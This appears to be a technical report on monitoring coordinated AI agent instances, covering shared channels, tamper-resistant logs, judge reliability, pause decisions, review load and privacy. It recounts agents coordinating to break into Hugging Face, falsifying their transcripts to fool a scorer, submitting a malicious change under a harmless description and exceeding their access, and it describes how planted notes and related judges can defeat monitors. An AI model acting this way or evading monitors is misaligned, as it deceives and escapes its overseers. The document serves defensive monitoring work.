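Timing alone is not a reliable sign of coordination. On 11 July, after an instance posted a way into Hugging Face's systems on the board, the share of active instances taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The messages and the instances' reasoning show that the board caused this increase. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the instances stopped running at almost the same moment. Wijk and colleagues found no discussion of this on the board and think an outside process probably ended the runs,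 even though the stop looked more coordinated than the earlier increase.

The mailboxes on the board show that copying and independent invention can occur together. On 9 July, one instance created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another instance did the same because the main board had become crowded. In its reasoning, it described this as a new idea, and the investigators believe it was. Later, a third instance read another instance's mailbox about seven minutes after it was created and copied the arrangement. Only this last case has clear evidence of influence, because the instance read an existing mailbox just before making its own.

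A comparison also has to account for which task each instance was given. In the incident, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Instances with unsolvable tasks were much more likely to look for another way to pass, so they differed from the rest before they read any message.

Suppose 60% of the instances that read a shared board during an evaluation try to get outside access, compared with 10% of all other instances. The board appears to raise the rate by 50 percentage points, but if isolated instances with the same tasks try it 45% of the time, the board raises it by only about 15 points. About 170 independent runs in each group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level. In practice it would take more, because instances that read the same board influence one another and so their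 runs aren't independent.

Operators can run such an experiment once for each common type of task, save the results as a baseline, and repeat it when the model or the task changes. The monitor can then compare new activity with the baseline. Since operators can't run an experiment for every alarm, they can reserve further ones for cases where the logs leave real doubt.

### Permitted teamwork

Agents often cooperate because their operator wants them to. OpenAI trains its frontier models to use a collaboration tool, through which an instance can start a small number of helpers, give them tasks and exchange information. For example, a lead instance writes a plan, a helper reads it and writes an answer, and the lead reads the answer. These steps form the same kind of loop in the write–read graph that A and C formed. A monitor that flagged every loop would constantly flag ordinary teamwork.

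The monitor therefore needs a record of which instances belong together and which channels they may use. A company with 1,000 instances in 100 teams of ten has 999,000 possible arrows between instances, and only 9,000 of them stay within a team. If the monitor accepts arrows within a team that pass through the approved tool, it can ignore most legitimate exchanges and still watch more than 99% of the possible arrows.

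But teams also cooperate with one another. An instance may fix a bug that another team's instance reported, and people and agents use code repositories partly to build on strangers' changes. The monitor should have a separate baseline for each system, because a request for help that is normal in a bug tracker would be strange on a package server. A company that introduces a new kind of teamwork should expect more false alarms until it updates the baselines.

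Permission to use a channel doesn't cover everything sent through it. Two members of an approved team could use the approved tool to work out who wrote anonymous survey replies, so the monitor still has to check what permitted exchanges produce.

Permitted cooperation may encourage unauthorised cooperation. OpenAI believes that its models began using improvised channels because training with its collaboration tool had taught them that working with other agents helps. In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, increased sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have reported little change.

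### What isolation removes

When an operator removes or divides a shared system, there are fewer possible connections between instances to monitor. If 1,000 instances can all write to one server, there are 499,500 pairs that could communicate through it. If each group of ten has a separate server, there are only 4,500. If each instance has its own copy and nothing passes between the copies, instances can't use that system to exchange messages.

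Isolation also makes the remaining alarms easier to interpret. In an office where agents cooperate, the monitor has to judge whether an exchange was harmful. The ExploitGym instances were supposed to be separate, so a single confirmed message between two of them showed that something had gone wrong. The operator didn't need to wait for suspicious content or a high total score.

An operator can test this separation before relying on it by placing a unique, harmless string in one instance's files and searching for it in every other instance's transcript. If the string turns up, there is a channel the operator didn't know about. If it doesn't, the test shows only that no instance passed on that string during the run.

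Instances usually share a system for a reason. OpenAI introduced its internal package server partly as a safety measure, so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public sites, and partly to make installation more reliable. A separate copy for each instance would take more storage and maintenance than a common store of approved packages. Instances could read from that store but not write to it, and keep temporary files in a private area. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment and began moving high-risk work into more strongly isolated virtual machines.

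Even then, instances that share processors or network connections can still influence one another by slowing one another down. The outage of 4 July was an accidental version of the load effects that Lampson described, since it affected other users of the server without anyone sending them a message. If an instance reaches the internet, the shared system may belong to another company, whose logs the operator usually can't see.

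## Keeping the monitor's records and judgement reliable

A monitor with memory can save a mistake and reuse it in later verdicts, whereas a single-transcript monitor's mistake affects only one verdict. For example, if the cross-instance judge wrongly notes that the survey replies carry no respondent codes, every later check of the survey folder will retrieve that note, and the voucher table and the names file will look harmless each time.

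Even rare errors can reach many verdicts this way. If 1% of the stored records are wrong and the judge reads twelve records per review, about 11% of reviews include at least one wrong record (1 − 0.99¹²). The verdicts also go into memory, so a wrong verdict can become evidence for later ones. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems*, a guide to protecting the memory of working agents, describes how one corrupted entry can change an agent's behaviour long after the session that produced it. In a monitor's memory, such an entry can hide harm or keep suspicion on somebody who did nothing wrong.

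### Altered and missing records

During the July incident, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found false passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An automated search identified 96 but missed several that the investigators found in other ways, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. When the agents gave a reason for wanting to change their transcripts, it was to mislead the evaluation's automatic scorer, not people.

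The investigators could not rule out subtler alterations. They thought large-scale tampering was unlikely because they would have expected to find some intermediate-sized attempts too. The agents' preparations also remained visible in the transcripts. A monitor that detected these preparations could have marked everything after them as doubtful, which is safer than deciding which later lines are false.

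Missing records were more common than altered ones. Most of the transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased recent entries. Together, the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A monitor's memory can therefore be incomplete even if nobody tampers with it.

### Logs that agents cannot rewrite

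The first defence is to stop agents from altering the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use a plain log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends allowing only the runtime, the software that runs the agent, to write to the log, and using append-only storage, where programs can add entries but not change or delete them. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems.

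A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. For each record *r*ᵢ, the logging software calculates *h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's hash. If somebody edits the second record in a log of six, *h*₂ to *h*₆ all change. Whoever controls the log could recalculate these hashes, so another party has to keep a copy of the original *h*₆, which the edited log will no longer match.

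The hash chain protects the entries in the log, but it can't reveal an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for agents, excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. The experiment is small, but one would expect the hash chain to fail here, because if the software leaves out an action before calculating the hashes, the hashes still match the incomplete log.

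An outside log helps only if the agents can't access it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages and saw none succeed, but they couldn't rule out changes made on the last day. The operator should therefore send the outside log to a system for which no agent has credentials.

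### A comparison of two records

Suppose the company in the survey case has given each instance its own credential, and the file store keeps its own log of writes. The monitor compares that log with the tool calls in the transcripts. Both include a hash of each file's contents, shortened here to three characters.

| File in the survey folder | Write in the transcripts | Write in the file store's log | Result |
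|---|---|---|---|
| replies | instance 31, 09:00:12, hash a41 | instance 31, 09:00:12, hash a41 | records agree |
| codes | instance 32, 09:04:40, hash 7c0 | instance 32, 09:04:41, hash e92 | contents differ |
| names | none | instance 33, 09:05:30, hash 5b8 | transcript lacks the write |
| summary | instance 31, 09:07:02, hash d17 | none | file store lacks the write |

The times for the codes file differ by a second, which an ordinary clock error would explain. The different hashes need another explanation.

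The monitor has to compare the transcripts and the file store in both directions. If it starts from the transcripts, it checks whether the recorded writes really happened, and finds the problems with the codes and summary files. If it starts from the file store, it checks whether the transcripts are complete, and finds that they omit the write of the names file. The first check alone would miss this file, which is the one that connects the replies to people. Zhao takes this pair of checks from financial auditing.

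None of the mismatches proves tampering. Some program between the instance and the store may have converted the codes file to another format, another program may have used instance 33's credential, and the summary may have failed to save. The monitor should store both versions and mark them as conflicting. It should rely on the file store to decide what the folder contains, because the instances can't write to the store's log.

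Zhao describes a similar invented case, in which a signed agent log lists three emails but the mail gateway shows four. A person could have sent the fourth from the same account, so Zhao classes the case as undecidable and names the record that would settle it. A monitor also needs to be able to answer "undecidable". Otherwise it has to choose "harmful" or "harmless" even when the log it needs to decide is missing.

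One well-documented violation disproves the claim that all actions followed a rule. But to confirm the claim, the operator needs a record that would have shown any violation, and Zhao proves that an agent's own log can't be that record, no matter how well it is signed. A ledger entry such as "no instance has copied the replies elsewhere" is therefore safe to store only if an outside log covers every place the replies could go.

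### Accurate records that mislead the judge

A record can be accurate and still contain misleading text. Suppose an employee corrects the spelling in the survey folder's files and leaves a note there that reads "All files here checked, no need to look again". If the monitor retrieves the note, the judge may treat it as a reason to stop checking, or even as an instruction. A language model receives instructions and evidence as text in the same context window, and it can confuse them.

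People can also write such text on purpose. Brown and colleagues' monitor missed 116 of the 644 red-team sessions that contained such text, or 18%. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of going unnoticed, someone who made five attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because repeated attempts leave related evidence in the monitor's memory.

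The figure does not measure how often the misleading text changed a verdict. The monitor may have caught some sessions because the text looked suspicious, and it may have missed others where it would have missed the underlying request even without the text. Measuring the effect would have required showing the judge the same sessions with the text removed.

One defence is to label every piece of text with its source. Microsoft recommends recording the source, identity, time and model version for each memory entry, and treating retrieved entries as "candidate context, not authoritative truth". From the labels, the judge can tell that an employee wrote the note about checked files, not the monitor or the security team.

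The operator should also keep evidence separate from instructions. The judge's instructions can be kept in a fixed place that only the operator can edit, and the retrieved records in separate, marked fields. The instructions should state that nothing in a record can change the judge's task. If a record contains a claim of approval, the monitor can check for that approval in the system that grants it. In Zhao's example, an agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the authorisation server had no matching permission, so the confirmation didn't count.

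*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) combines several of these ideas to protect working agents. The system first removes hidden characters from incoming text and searches it for known signs of manipulation. When it finds one, a separate model keeps the factual content and drops the instructions. The system labels each passage with its source and a level of trust: medium for users and other agents, low for tool results and retrieved documents, and "untrusted" for anything the filter has flagged.

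The agent's memory is an append-only store in which each entry records its source type, author, time and content hash. A changed entry counts as a warning sign. If warning signs and blocked actions make up more than 30% of the last 20 actions, the system checks later actions more strictly. It also includes the memory in its regular snapshots, so restoring an earlier state removes false memories along with unwanted files.

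A monitor shouldn't copy the filter exactly. A filter that dropped instructions would have deleted the evidence on the July message board, which was the requests that agents sent one another. The monitor can instead keep the original text in its store and give the judge a labelled description, such as "instance 12 asks other instances for the voucher table".

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, both without attacks and under five kinds of attack. In the simplest setup, the share of runs with unsafe behaviour fell from 51% to 29%. Adding only a safety policy to the agent's prompt reduced it to 41%, almost half of the full improvement. Invented history was among the hardest problems, and in a setup where the agent kept a lasting memory of its skills, about 56% of the runs with a false history were still unsafe. The tools were simulated, and the tests measured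 what agents did, not how well a monitor judged them. The store is a sensible model for a monitor's memory, but nobody has shown how much it would improve a monitor.

### A weak judge or a related one

Even with good records, the judge can reach the wrong verdict. The operator may have to choose between a weaker trusted model, which can have trouble following the agents' work, and a stronger model related to the agents, which may share their faults or even judge in their favor.

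*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six cheaper models could monitor Claude Opus 4.6. The test used 1,037 transcripts in which the agent pursued a hidden harmful task during system administration work, and 620 harmless ones. To make the test difficult, the benchmark's makers had revised the harmful transcripts to look less suspicious and removed the agent's reasoning.

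Each monitor used extraction, selecting passages in one step and scoring them in another. In 52% of the 1,200 misses the researchers examined, the monitor never noticed the harmful action, and in 3% it noticed only part of it. In another 23% it described the harmful behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation, and in the remaining 23% it recognised the harm but gave too low a score. Many of the misses would therefore have remained even with better retrieval, because the monitor already had the evidence.

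The researchers then used ordinary software and a small model to add notes to the transcripts on which steps had touched the same file, which matched known security warning signs, and which went beyond what the task allowed. These notes resemble the links that a monitor with memory stores, and they raised recall for five of the six monitors. Qwen3.6-Flash did particularly well but still caught only 51.8% of the harmful transcripts at a false positive rate of 5%. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that weak monitors are not yet good enough to make the final decision when attacks are clever.

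A smaller test on 400 transcripts used a better model for one step at a time, either selecting passages or giving the verdict. The AUC was 0.68 when GPT-4.1 mini did both steps and 0.81 when GPT-5.4 mini did both. Using GPT-5.4 mini only for the verdict gave 0.80, while using it only to select passages brought no improvement. An operator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the model that gives the verdict. However, this result comes from single transcripts, and selecting records from thousands of them is harder.

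A strong judge can be hard to trust when it is related to the agents, as Wijk and colleagues found. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. They report that the model made mistakes they didn't notice for some time, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It could also have lied. They found no case of this, but weren't confident they would have detected one.

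In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that wrote up the episode did not state plainly that this was deceptive. The investigators then had another copy of the model review the episode, but this made the account worse, because the second copy replied that the first might have overstated the problem.

A strong judge doesn't have to be related to the agents. After the break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from another developer, to decipher most of the agents' encrypted material, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This shows that an unrelated model can read difficult material, but not that it would judge intentions well. Strong models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so using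 an unrelated judge reduces the risk of shared faults but doesn't remove it.

An operator that has to use a related model as a judge should let it raise alarms but not cancel them. Suppose a weaker trusted judge catches 50% of harmful efforts and a stronger related one catches 80%, each with a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors were independent, acting on an alarm from either would catch 90% of harmful efforts and flag about 10% of harmless work. Acting only when both raise an alarm would catch 40% and flag 0.25%. But if the related model protected the agents by never raising an alarm, acting on either alarm would still catch 50% of harmful efforts, while requiring both would catch none.

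### Planted tests, expiry and corrections

An operator can find some of these errors by planting cases whose correct answer it knows. Different cases test different parts of the monitor.

| Planted case | Correct result | Likely fault if the monitor gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a transcript with one write removed | the comparison reports a missing write | records |
| Three invented files that together identify people | all three reach the judge | links or retrieval |
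| The same three files and a reassuring note | the verdict stays the same | labels or judge |
| Forty similar requests from unrelated people | no alarm | threshold or judge |

Zhao proposes, but has not run, a fuller test of the records. The tester starts with complete logs that contain known violations, then deletes fields, entries or the whole independent log. The tester counts correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false accusations, and measures the time per check. OpenAI similarly recommends, for security in general, that a company's own AI agents continuously try to break its protections, because a safe configuration can become unsafe after a few unrelated changes.

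Passing a test with planted cases is limited evidence of high recall. A monitor that catches all 30 planted cases could still have a true recall as low as about 90%, since at that recall it would catch all 30 about 4% of the time. To support a claim of 99%, the operator would need about 300 cases without a miss. Even then, the result covers only harm that resembles the planted cases. The operator also has to remove the planted records afterwards, or they will take up places in the judge's input and raise suspicion about real work.

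Deleting memory entries after a set time limits how long an undetected error can do damage. If reviews retrieve a wrong entry five times a day, deleting it after 30 days means it affects at most 150 reviews. Facts from infrastructure logs, such as which instance wrote to which folder, can be kept longer than suspicion scores, summaries and verdicts, which depend on a model's judgement. One reason for this distinction is that ambiguous entries kept too long caused many false positives in the red-team exercise.

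An error can remain in the monitor's records past its expiry date if the monitor carries it into new entries. For example, a mistaken verdict from March might influence a summary in April, which then influences a verdict in May. Each entry has a new date, so the error doesn't expire with the original verdict. To prevent this, each new judgement should keep references to the logged facts behind it, and the monitor should not count earlier judgements as additional evidence.

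An append-only store doesn't let anyone overwrite a wrong entry. Instead, the monitor adds a correction that points to the old entry, and from then on retrieves the two together. It also has to find the verdicts that relied on the error. Microsoft recommends logging every time a system reads or changes a memory, and tracking where the memory's contents have spread. With such a log, the operator could list the reviews that used the wrong note about respondent codes and repeat only those. Restoring last week's snapshot would also remove the note, but it would discard a week of correct records.

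### The case for simple logs

A network log avoids many of these problems. It records which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a sandbox contacts a forbidden address doesn't interpret text, so no note can stop the alarm. The rule also shares no faults with the agents.

The July incident supports this argument, because the alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from ordinary security tools. The June alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to find which are open. OpenAI's responders could have acted on it without a better AI judge.

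The usual reply is that there is far too much data for people to read. Most transcripts in the investigation were very long, often millions of tokens, and Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 of computing credits in six days to analyse them. They consider a similar investigation in that time completely infeasible without AI. Network logs are large too. If 1,000 instances take 200 actions a day and each action opens ten connections, the log grows by two million lines a day. At five seconds a line, one person would need almost a year of eight-hour days to read one day's log.

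That is a good reason to automate the reading, but not always to use a language model, because a fixed rule can check two million addresses in seconds. A language model is needed when the connections are permitted and the harm is in the content sent through them. For example, the agents posted on the message board through a package server they were allowed to use, and the survey case would leave nothing unusual in a network log.

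The operator can also use the simple log to check the AI judge. If the judge reports that a group of instances had no outside contact but the network log shows forty connections to an unknown server, the operator can tell without relying on another model that the judge or its records are wrong.

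## Delay, human review and privacy in operation

When the monitor raises an alarm, the operator has to decide how much to stop. The mildest response is to refuse one action, such as writing the names file to the survey folder. The operator can also hold the action until a person reviews it, pause the instance, pause every instance linked to it, or close the shared system.

Refusing the last step is enough when that step creates the harm, as it does in the survey case. But the instance may look for another way to finish its task, so repeated refusals are a reason to pause it. Pausing one instance achieves little if others are working with it. Pausing all the linked instances works only if the links are correct, and it misses any instance the monitor hasn't found. Closing the shared system stops those instances too, but it also stops everyone using it for ordinary work.

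Whoever closes a shared system should save its contents as evidence. OpenAI says it preserved the package server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July, and that it also revoked the agents' credentials. Instances could otherwise have used those credentials on any other system that accepted them.

The choice of response depends on how easily the operator can undo the harm and how sure the monitor is.

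| Evidence | Harm that is easy to undo | Harm that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Weak suspicion | let the action run and review it later | hold the action for review |
| Strong evidence against one instance | refuse the action | pause the instance |
| Strong evidence that several instances form one effort | pause the most closely linked instances | pause every linked instance and close the shared system |

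Harm can become harder to undo while the operator is deciding. In the survey case, moving the names file out of the folder solves the problem only if nobody has already opened it alongside the replies, because moving it doesn't erase what a reader has learned. The operator can check the file store's log of reads to see whether anyone has opened both.

### Pausing 200 instances or waiting an hour

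Suppose the monitor links 200 instances to one suspected effort, and a reviewer needs an hour to find out whether the alarm is correct. The operator can pause all 200 for that hour or let them keep working. The figures in this example are invented.

If an hour of one instance's work is worth 30 euros, pausing on a false alarm wastes 6,000 euros. Some tasks will also have to restart, for example because a login has expired. If 20 instances each lose four hours of work this way, the total rises to 8,400 euros.

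If the alarm is true and the operator waits, the instances take another 5,000 actions, at 25 an hour per instance. If 1% of those actions are harmful and each harmful one costs 1,000 euros to put right, waiting costs 50,000 euros.

Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true. Pausing is cheaper on average if *p* × 50,000 is more than (1 − *p*) × 8,400, which is the case when *p* is above about 14%. This threshold depends heavily on the cost of repairing the harm.

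| Cost of putting one harmful action right | Cost of waiting an hour on a true alarm | Pause if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | 2,500 euros | 77% |
| 1,000 euros | 50,000 euros | 14% |
| 40,000 euros | 2,000,000 euros | 0.4% |

The operator can pause only some of the 200 instances. Suppose 30 of them used the same folder, while the other 170 only sent similar text, and the 30 account for 80% of the expected harm. In the middle row of the table, pausing the 30 costs 1,260 euros on a false alarm and saves 40,000 on a true one, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 3%. Pausing the other 170 costs 7,140 euros and saves 10,000, so *p* must be above 42%. This is another reason to record the kind of link between each pair of instances.

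The example assumes that harm grows steadily, which is optimistic if instances share what they find. In the July incident, most of the active instances joined the attack within hours of one message, so a second hour of waiting could have allowed far more harm than the first. A pause can also do damage, for example by leaving two databases incomplete when an instance is halfway through moving records between them. The operator should therefore let the instance reach a safe stopping point unless the move itself is the suspected harm.

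### Checks before an action and reviews afterwards

Checking an action before it runs can prevent the harm, but the instance has to wait for the verdict. If every check takes three seconds, 1,000 instances that each take 200 actions a day together lose about 167 hours of working time a day. Brown and colleagues' system sends only a few requests to a slower judge, which limits the longer waits to those requests.

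Reviewing actions afterwards delays nobody and can draw on more evidence, such as the action's result, the instance's next steps, and what other instances did at the same time. But by then the first harmful action has already happened.

Monitors with memory also have a timing problem that single-transcript monitors don't. Suppose the replies are already in the survey folder, and two instances try to save the voucher table and the names file within the same second. If the monitor checks each write before the other is in its memory, it allows both. The operator can have it check writes to the same folder one at a time, or repeat the check shortly afterwards, when both writes are in memory.

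The delay before a later review depends on whether it is measured from the harmful action or from the end of the interaction. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a security news site, reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion. If an interaction lasts two days and the harmful action comes in the first hour, the review may come almost two days after the action.

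Where review is not routine, the delay can be much longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.

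Most operators will need both kinds of check. Payments, emails to outsiders and deletions without a backup justify a wait. A review within the hour is usually enough for edits to a code repository that stores every earlier version.

### The daily review load

The daily review takes *N* × *f* × *m* / 60 hours, where *N* is the number of transcripts a day, *f* is the share that the monitor flags and *m* is the minutes a person needs for each case. The table is based on assumed values of 10,000 transcripts a day (ten tasks for each of the 1,000 instances), 15 minutes per case and six hours of casework a day per reviewer.

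| Flag rate | Flags a day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.47% | 147 | 37 | 6.1 |
| 4.30% | 430 | 108 | 17.9 |

The first rate is a rough estimate for OpenAI's internal coding monitor. According to the news site AiNews, the monitor sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in about five months, or about seven a day, out of tens of millions of agent sessions. If there were 30 million sessions, that is one alert per 30,000 sessions. The last two rates are false positive rates from the tests by Brown and colleagues.

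The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure counts only the alerts that reached people, after a strong model had read each whole session at its highest reasoning effort. A low alert rate is good only if the monitor also catches most of the harm, and the alert count doesn't measure that.

A monitor with memory can reduce the review load by grouping related flags. If 147 flags form 21 cases of seven, and each case takes 40 minutes, the review takes 14 hours instead of 37. But one wrong decision then dismisses seven flags.

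Alarms can wait a long time for review even when there are enough reviewers for the average day. If alarms arrive at random and cases vary in length, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait for a single reviewer at *m* × *u* / (1 − *u*), where *m* is the average time a case takes and *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If cases take 15 minutes on average, the wait is 15 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, an hour at 80%, and almost five hours at 95%. Linked instances tend to set off alarms together, which makes the real wait longer. An operator that wants an answer within the hour therefore has to pay for reviewers who are often idle. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees.

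Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when most alarms are false. If one flag in a hundred is correct, a reviewer who dismisses them all is right 99% of the time. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and that staff routinely miss critical signals among the false ones. It adds that a reviewer may need to know the agent's field, for instance to decide whether the agent treated a bank customer unfairly or made a defensible judgement.

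Anthropic found that its staff had mistakenly dismissed some of its automated monitors' flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

A reviewer who opens only one of the linked transcripts is especially likely to dismiss the alarm wrongly, so the alarm has to include all of them and the reason the monitor linked them.

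### What developers say they run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's whole sequence of actions as it develops. OpenAI built it after an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, got around restrictions through steps that each looked acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

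OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but gives no figures. It judged all the missed actions low in severity. In one, the agent tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. A single attempt may well be minor, but ten instances doing this in a day would be a good reason for a monitor with memory to alert someone.

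Asking the user to decide is quick, and the user knows what the task was. It works less well for harm that involves several accounts. In the survey log, Lena could review her own two instances, but the phone-list instance ran under the IT desk's account. A user who wanted the harm would also resume the session. The operator therefore needs a reviewer who is independent of the users and is allowed to read all the linked records.

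OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a newer model that may have critical hacking abilities, it requires monitoring whenever the model has tools. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. For a company with 1,000 instances, that would be like running about 200 more.

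A staged design can greatly reduce overhead. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers for policy violations from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the risky part. OpenAI's system also works in stages, but it looks for behavior that is harder to detect, such as attempts to defeat safeguards over a long series of actions.

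OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could continue for an hour even if everyone meets the targets. Instances would post about 400 messages in that hour at the average rate of the message board's first three hours in July. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

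The company is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. Responders could then stop a whole group without first working out which instances are linked. But these groups aren't based on evidence about which instances are involved. In the survey case, halting by agent type would stop every office agent in the company, and halting one task would leave the other two running.

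In its August post, Anthropic describes a classifier for its internal cybersecurity evaluations that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in higher-risk training environments and reviews most other internal use of its frontier agents afterwards. Ending the task is a sensible default in a test, where a false alarm wastes little work, but a customer whose agent had worked for two days would probably prefer a pause.

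Google DeepMind has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) attributes most of the flags to misunderstandings or overeagerness and does not mention links between instances.

OpenAI's announcement *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related customer interactions. Anthropic's announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system and argues that detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires data that the monitor can correlate "across time and accounts".

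| Statement | Whose agents or requests | Linking across instances |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | its own long-running agents | not mentioned; the monitor reads one session |
| OpenAI, 18 August | its own training, evaluations and use of Astra | not mentioned |
| OpenAI, 19 August | customers' requests | yes, across related interactions |
| OpenAI, August incident report | its own research agents | staff must escalate unauthorised coordination, but the report describes no monitor that links instances |
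| Anthropic, 31 August | its own evaluations, training and internal agents | not mentioned |
| Anthropic, September | customers' requests | yes, across sessions and accounts |

Both companies discuss linking mainly as a defence against customers who misuse their models. They say much less about linking for their own agents, although the best-documented case of coordination happened among OpenAI's own agents. The companies may do more than they publish, but an operator who copied only the published designs for internal agents would get a good monitor that reads each transcript separately.

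### What linking exposes

Reviewing a linked case can expose more private information than reviewing a single transcript. If the monitor links 200 instances that worked for 60 people and the alarm is false, a reviewer who reads everything has looked through 60 people's work for no reason. If the monitor stored all three survey files in full, its reviewers could also match replies to names.

The operator can avoid much of this by storing less. The monitor needs only the column names, not the replies, to notice the problem in the survey folder. The monitor can also replace each account name with a code calculated using a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so the monitor can still link records. A reviewer sees the name only if the case requires it.

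The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still treats such codes as personal data for a company that can turn them back into names. Article 5 requires the company to collect data for a stated purpose, limit it to what is needed for that purpose, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, though it doesn't set a number of days. The regulation's introductory text accepts processing for network security as a legitimate interest, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The operator should therefore be able to explain why it needs each field and why it keeps the field for as long as it does.

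Article 35 requires a written assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 list nine signs of high risk, and in most cases two are enough to require an assessment. A monitor that links employees' agents may show at least three, because it monitors systematically, combines data sets, and concerns people who can't easily refuse their employer.

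Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Pausing an agent is unlikely to count as such a decision, but automatically dismissing the employee who started the agent would. This is a legal reason for human review, in addition to the practical ones.

In 2024, Anthropic tried a more private way of finding patterns with Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude. A model first summarised each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then grouped the summaries by their embeddings, and a model wrote a title and description for each group. Clio dropped groups with too few accounts or conversations and automatically checked the others for any private details that remained. Analysts could study the groups without reading the conversations. Clio helped Anthropic find a network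 of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although the individual conversations didn't look like violations.

Clio's privacy protections would remove much of the evidence that a monitor with memory needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a group must include at least 25 accounts to be shown. The forty developers who checked the same flaw would appear as a group, but the three survey instances would be left out. The summaries would probably also omit the folder's name. Clio was designed to analyse conversations that had already taken place, so it couldn't have blocked an action. An operator could use a similar system to choose subjects for closer study, but a monitor that may have to pause an instance needs records that identify that instance.

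### When customers limit the memory

Some customers require zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request, so a monitor has no past interactions to search. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* took the opposite approach, requiring 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models from 9 June 2026, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't change.

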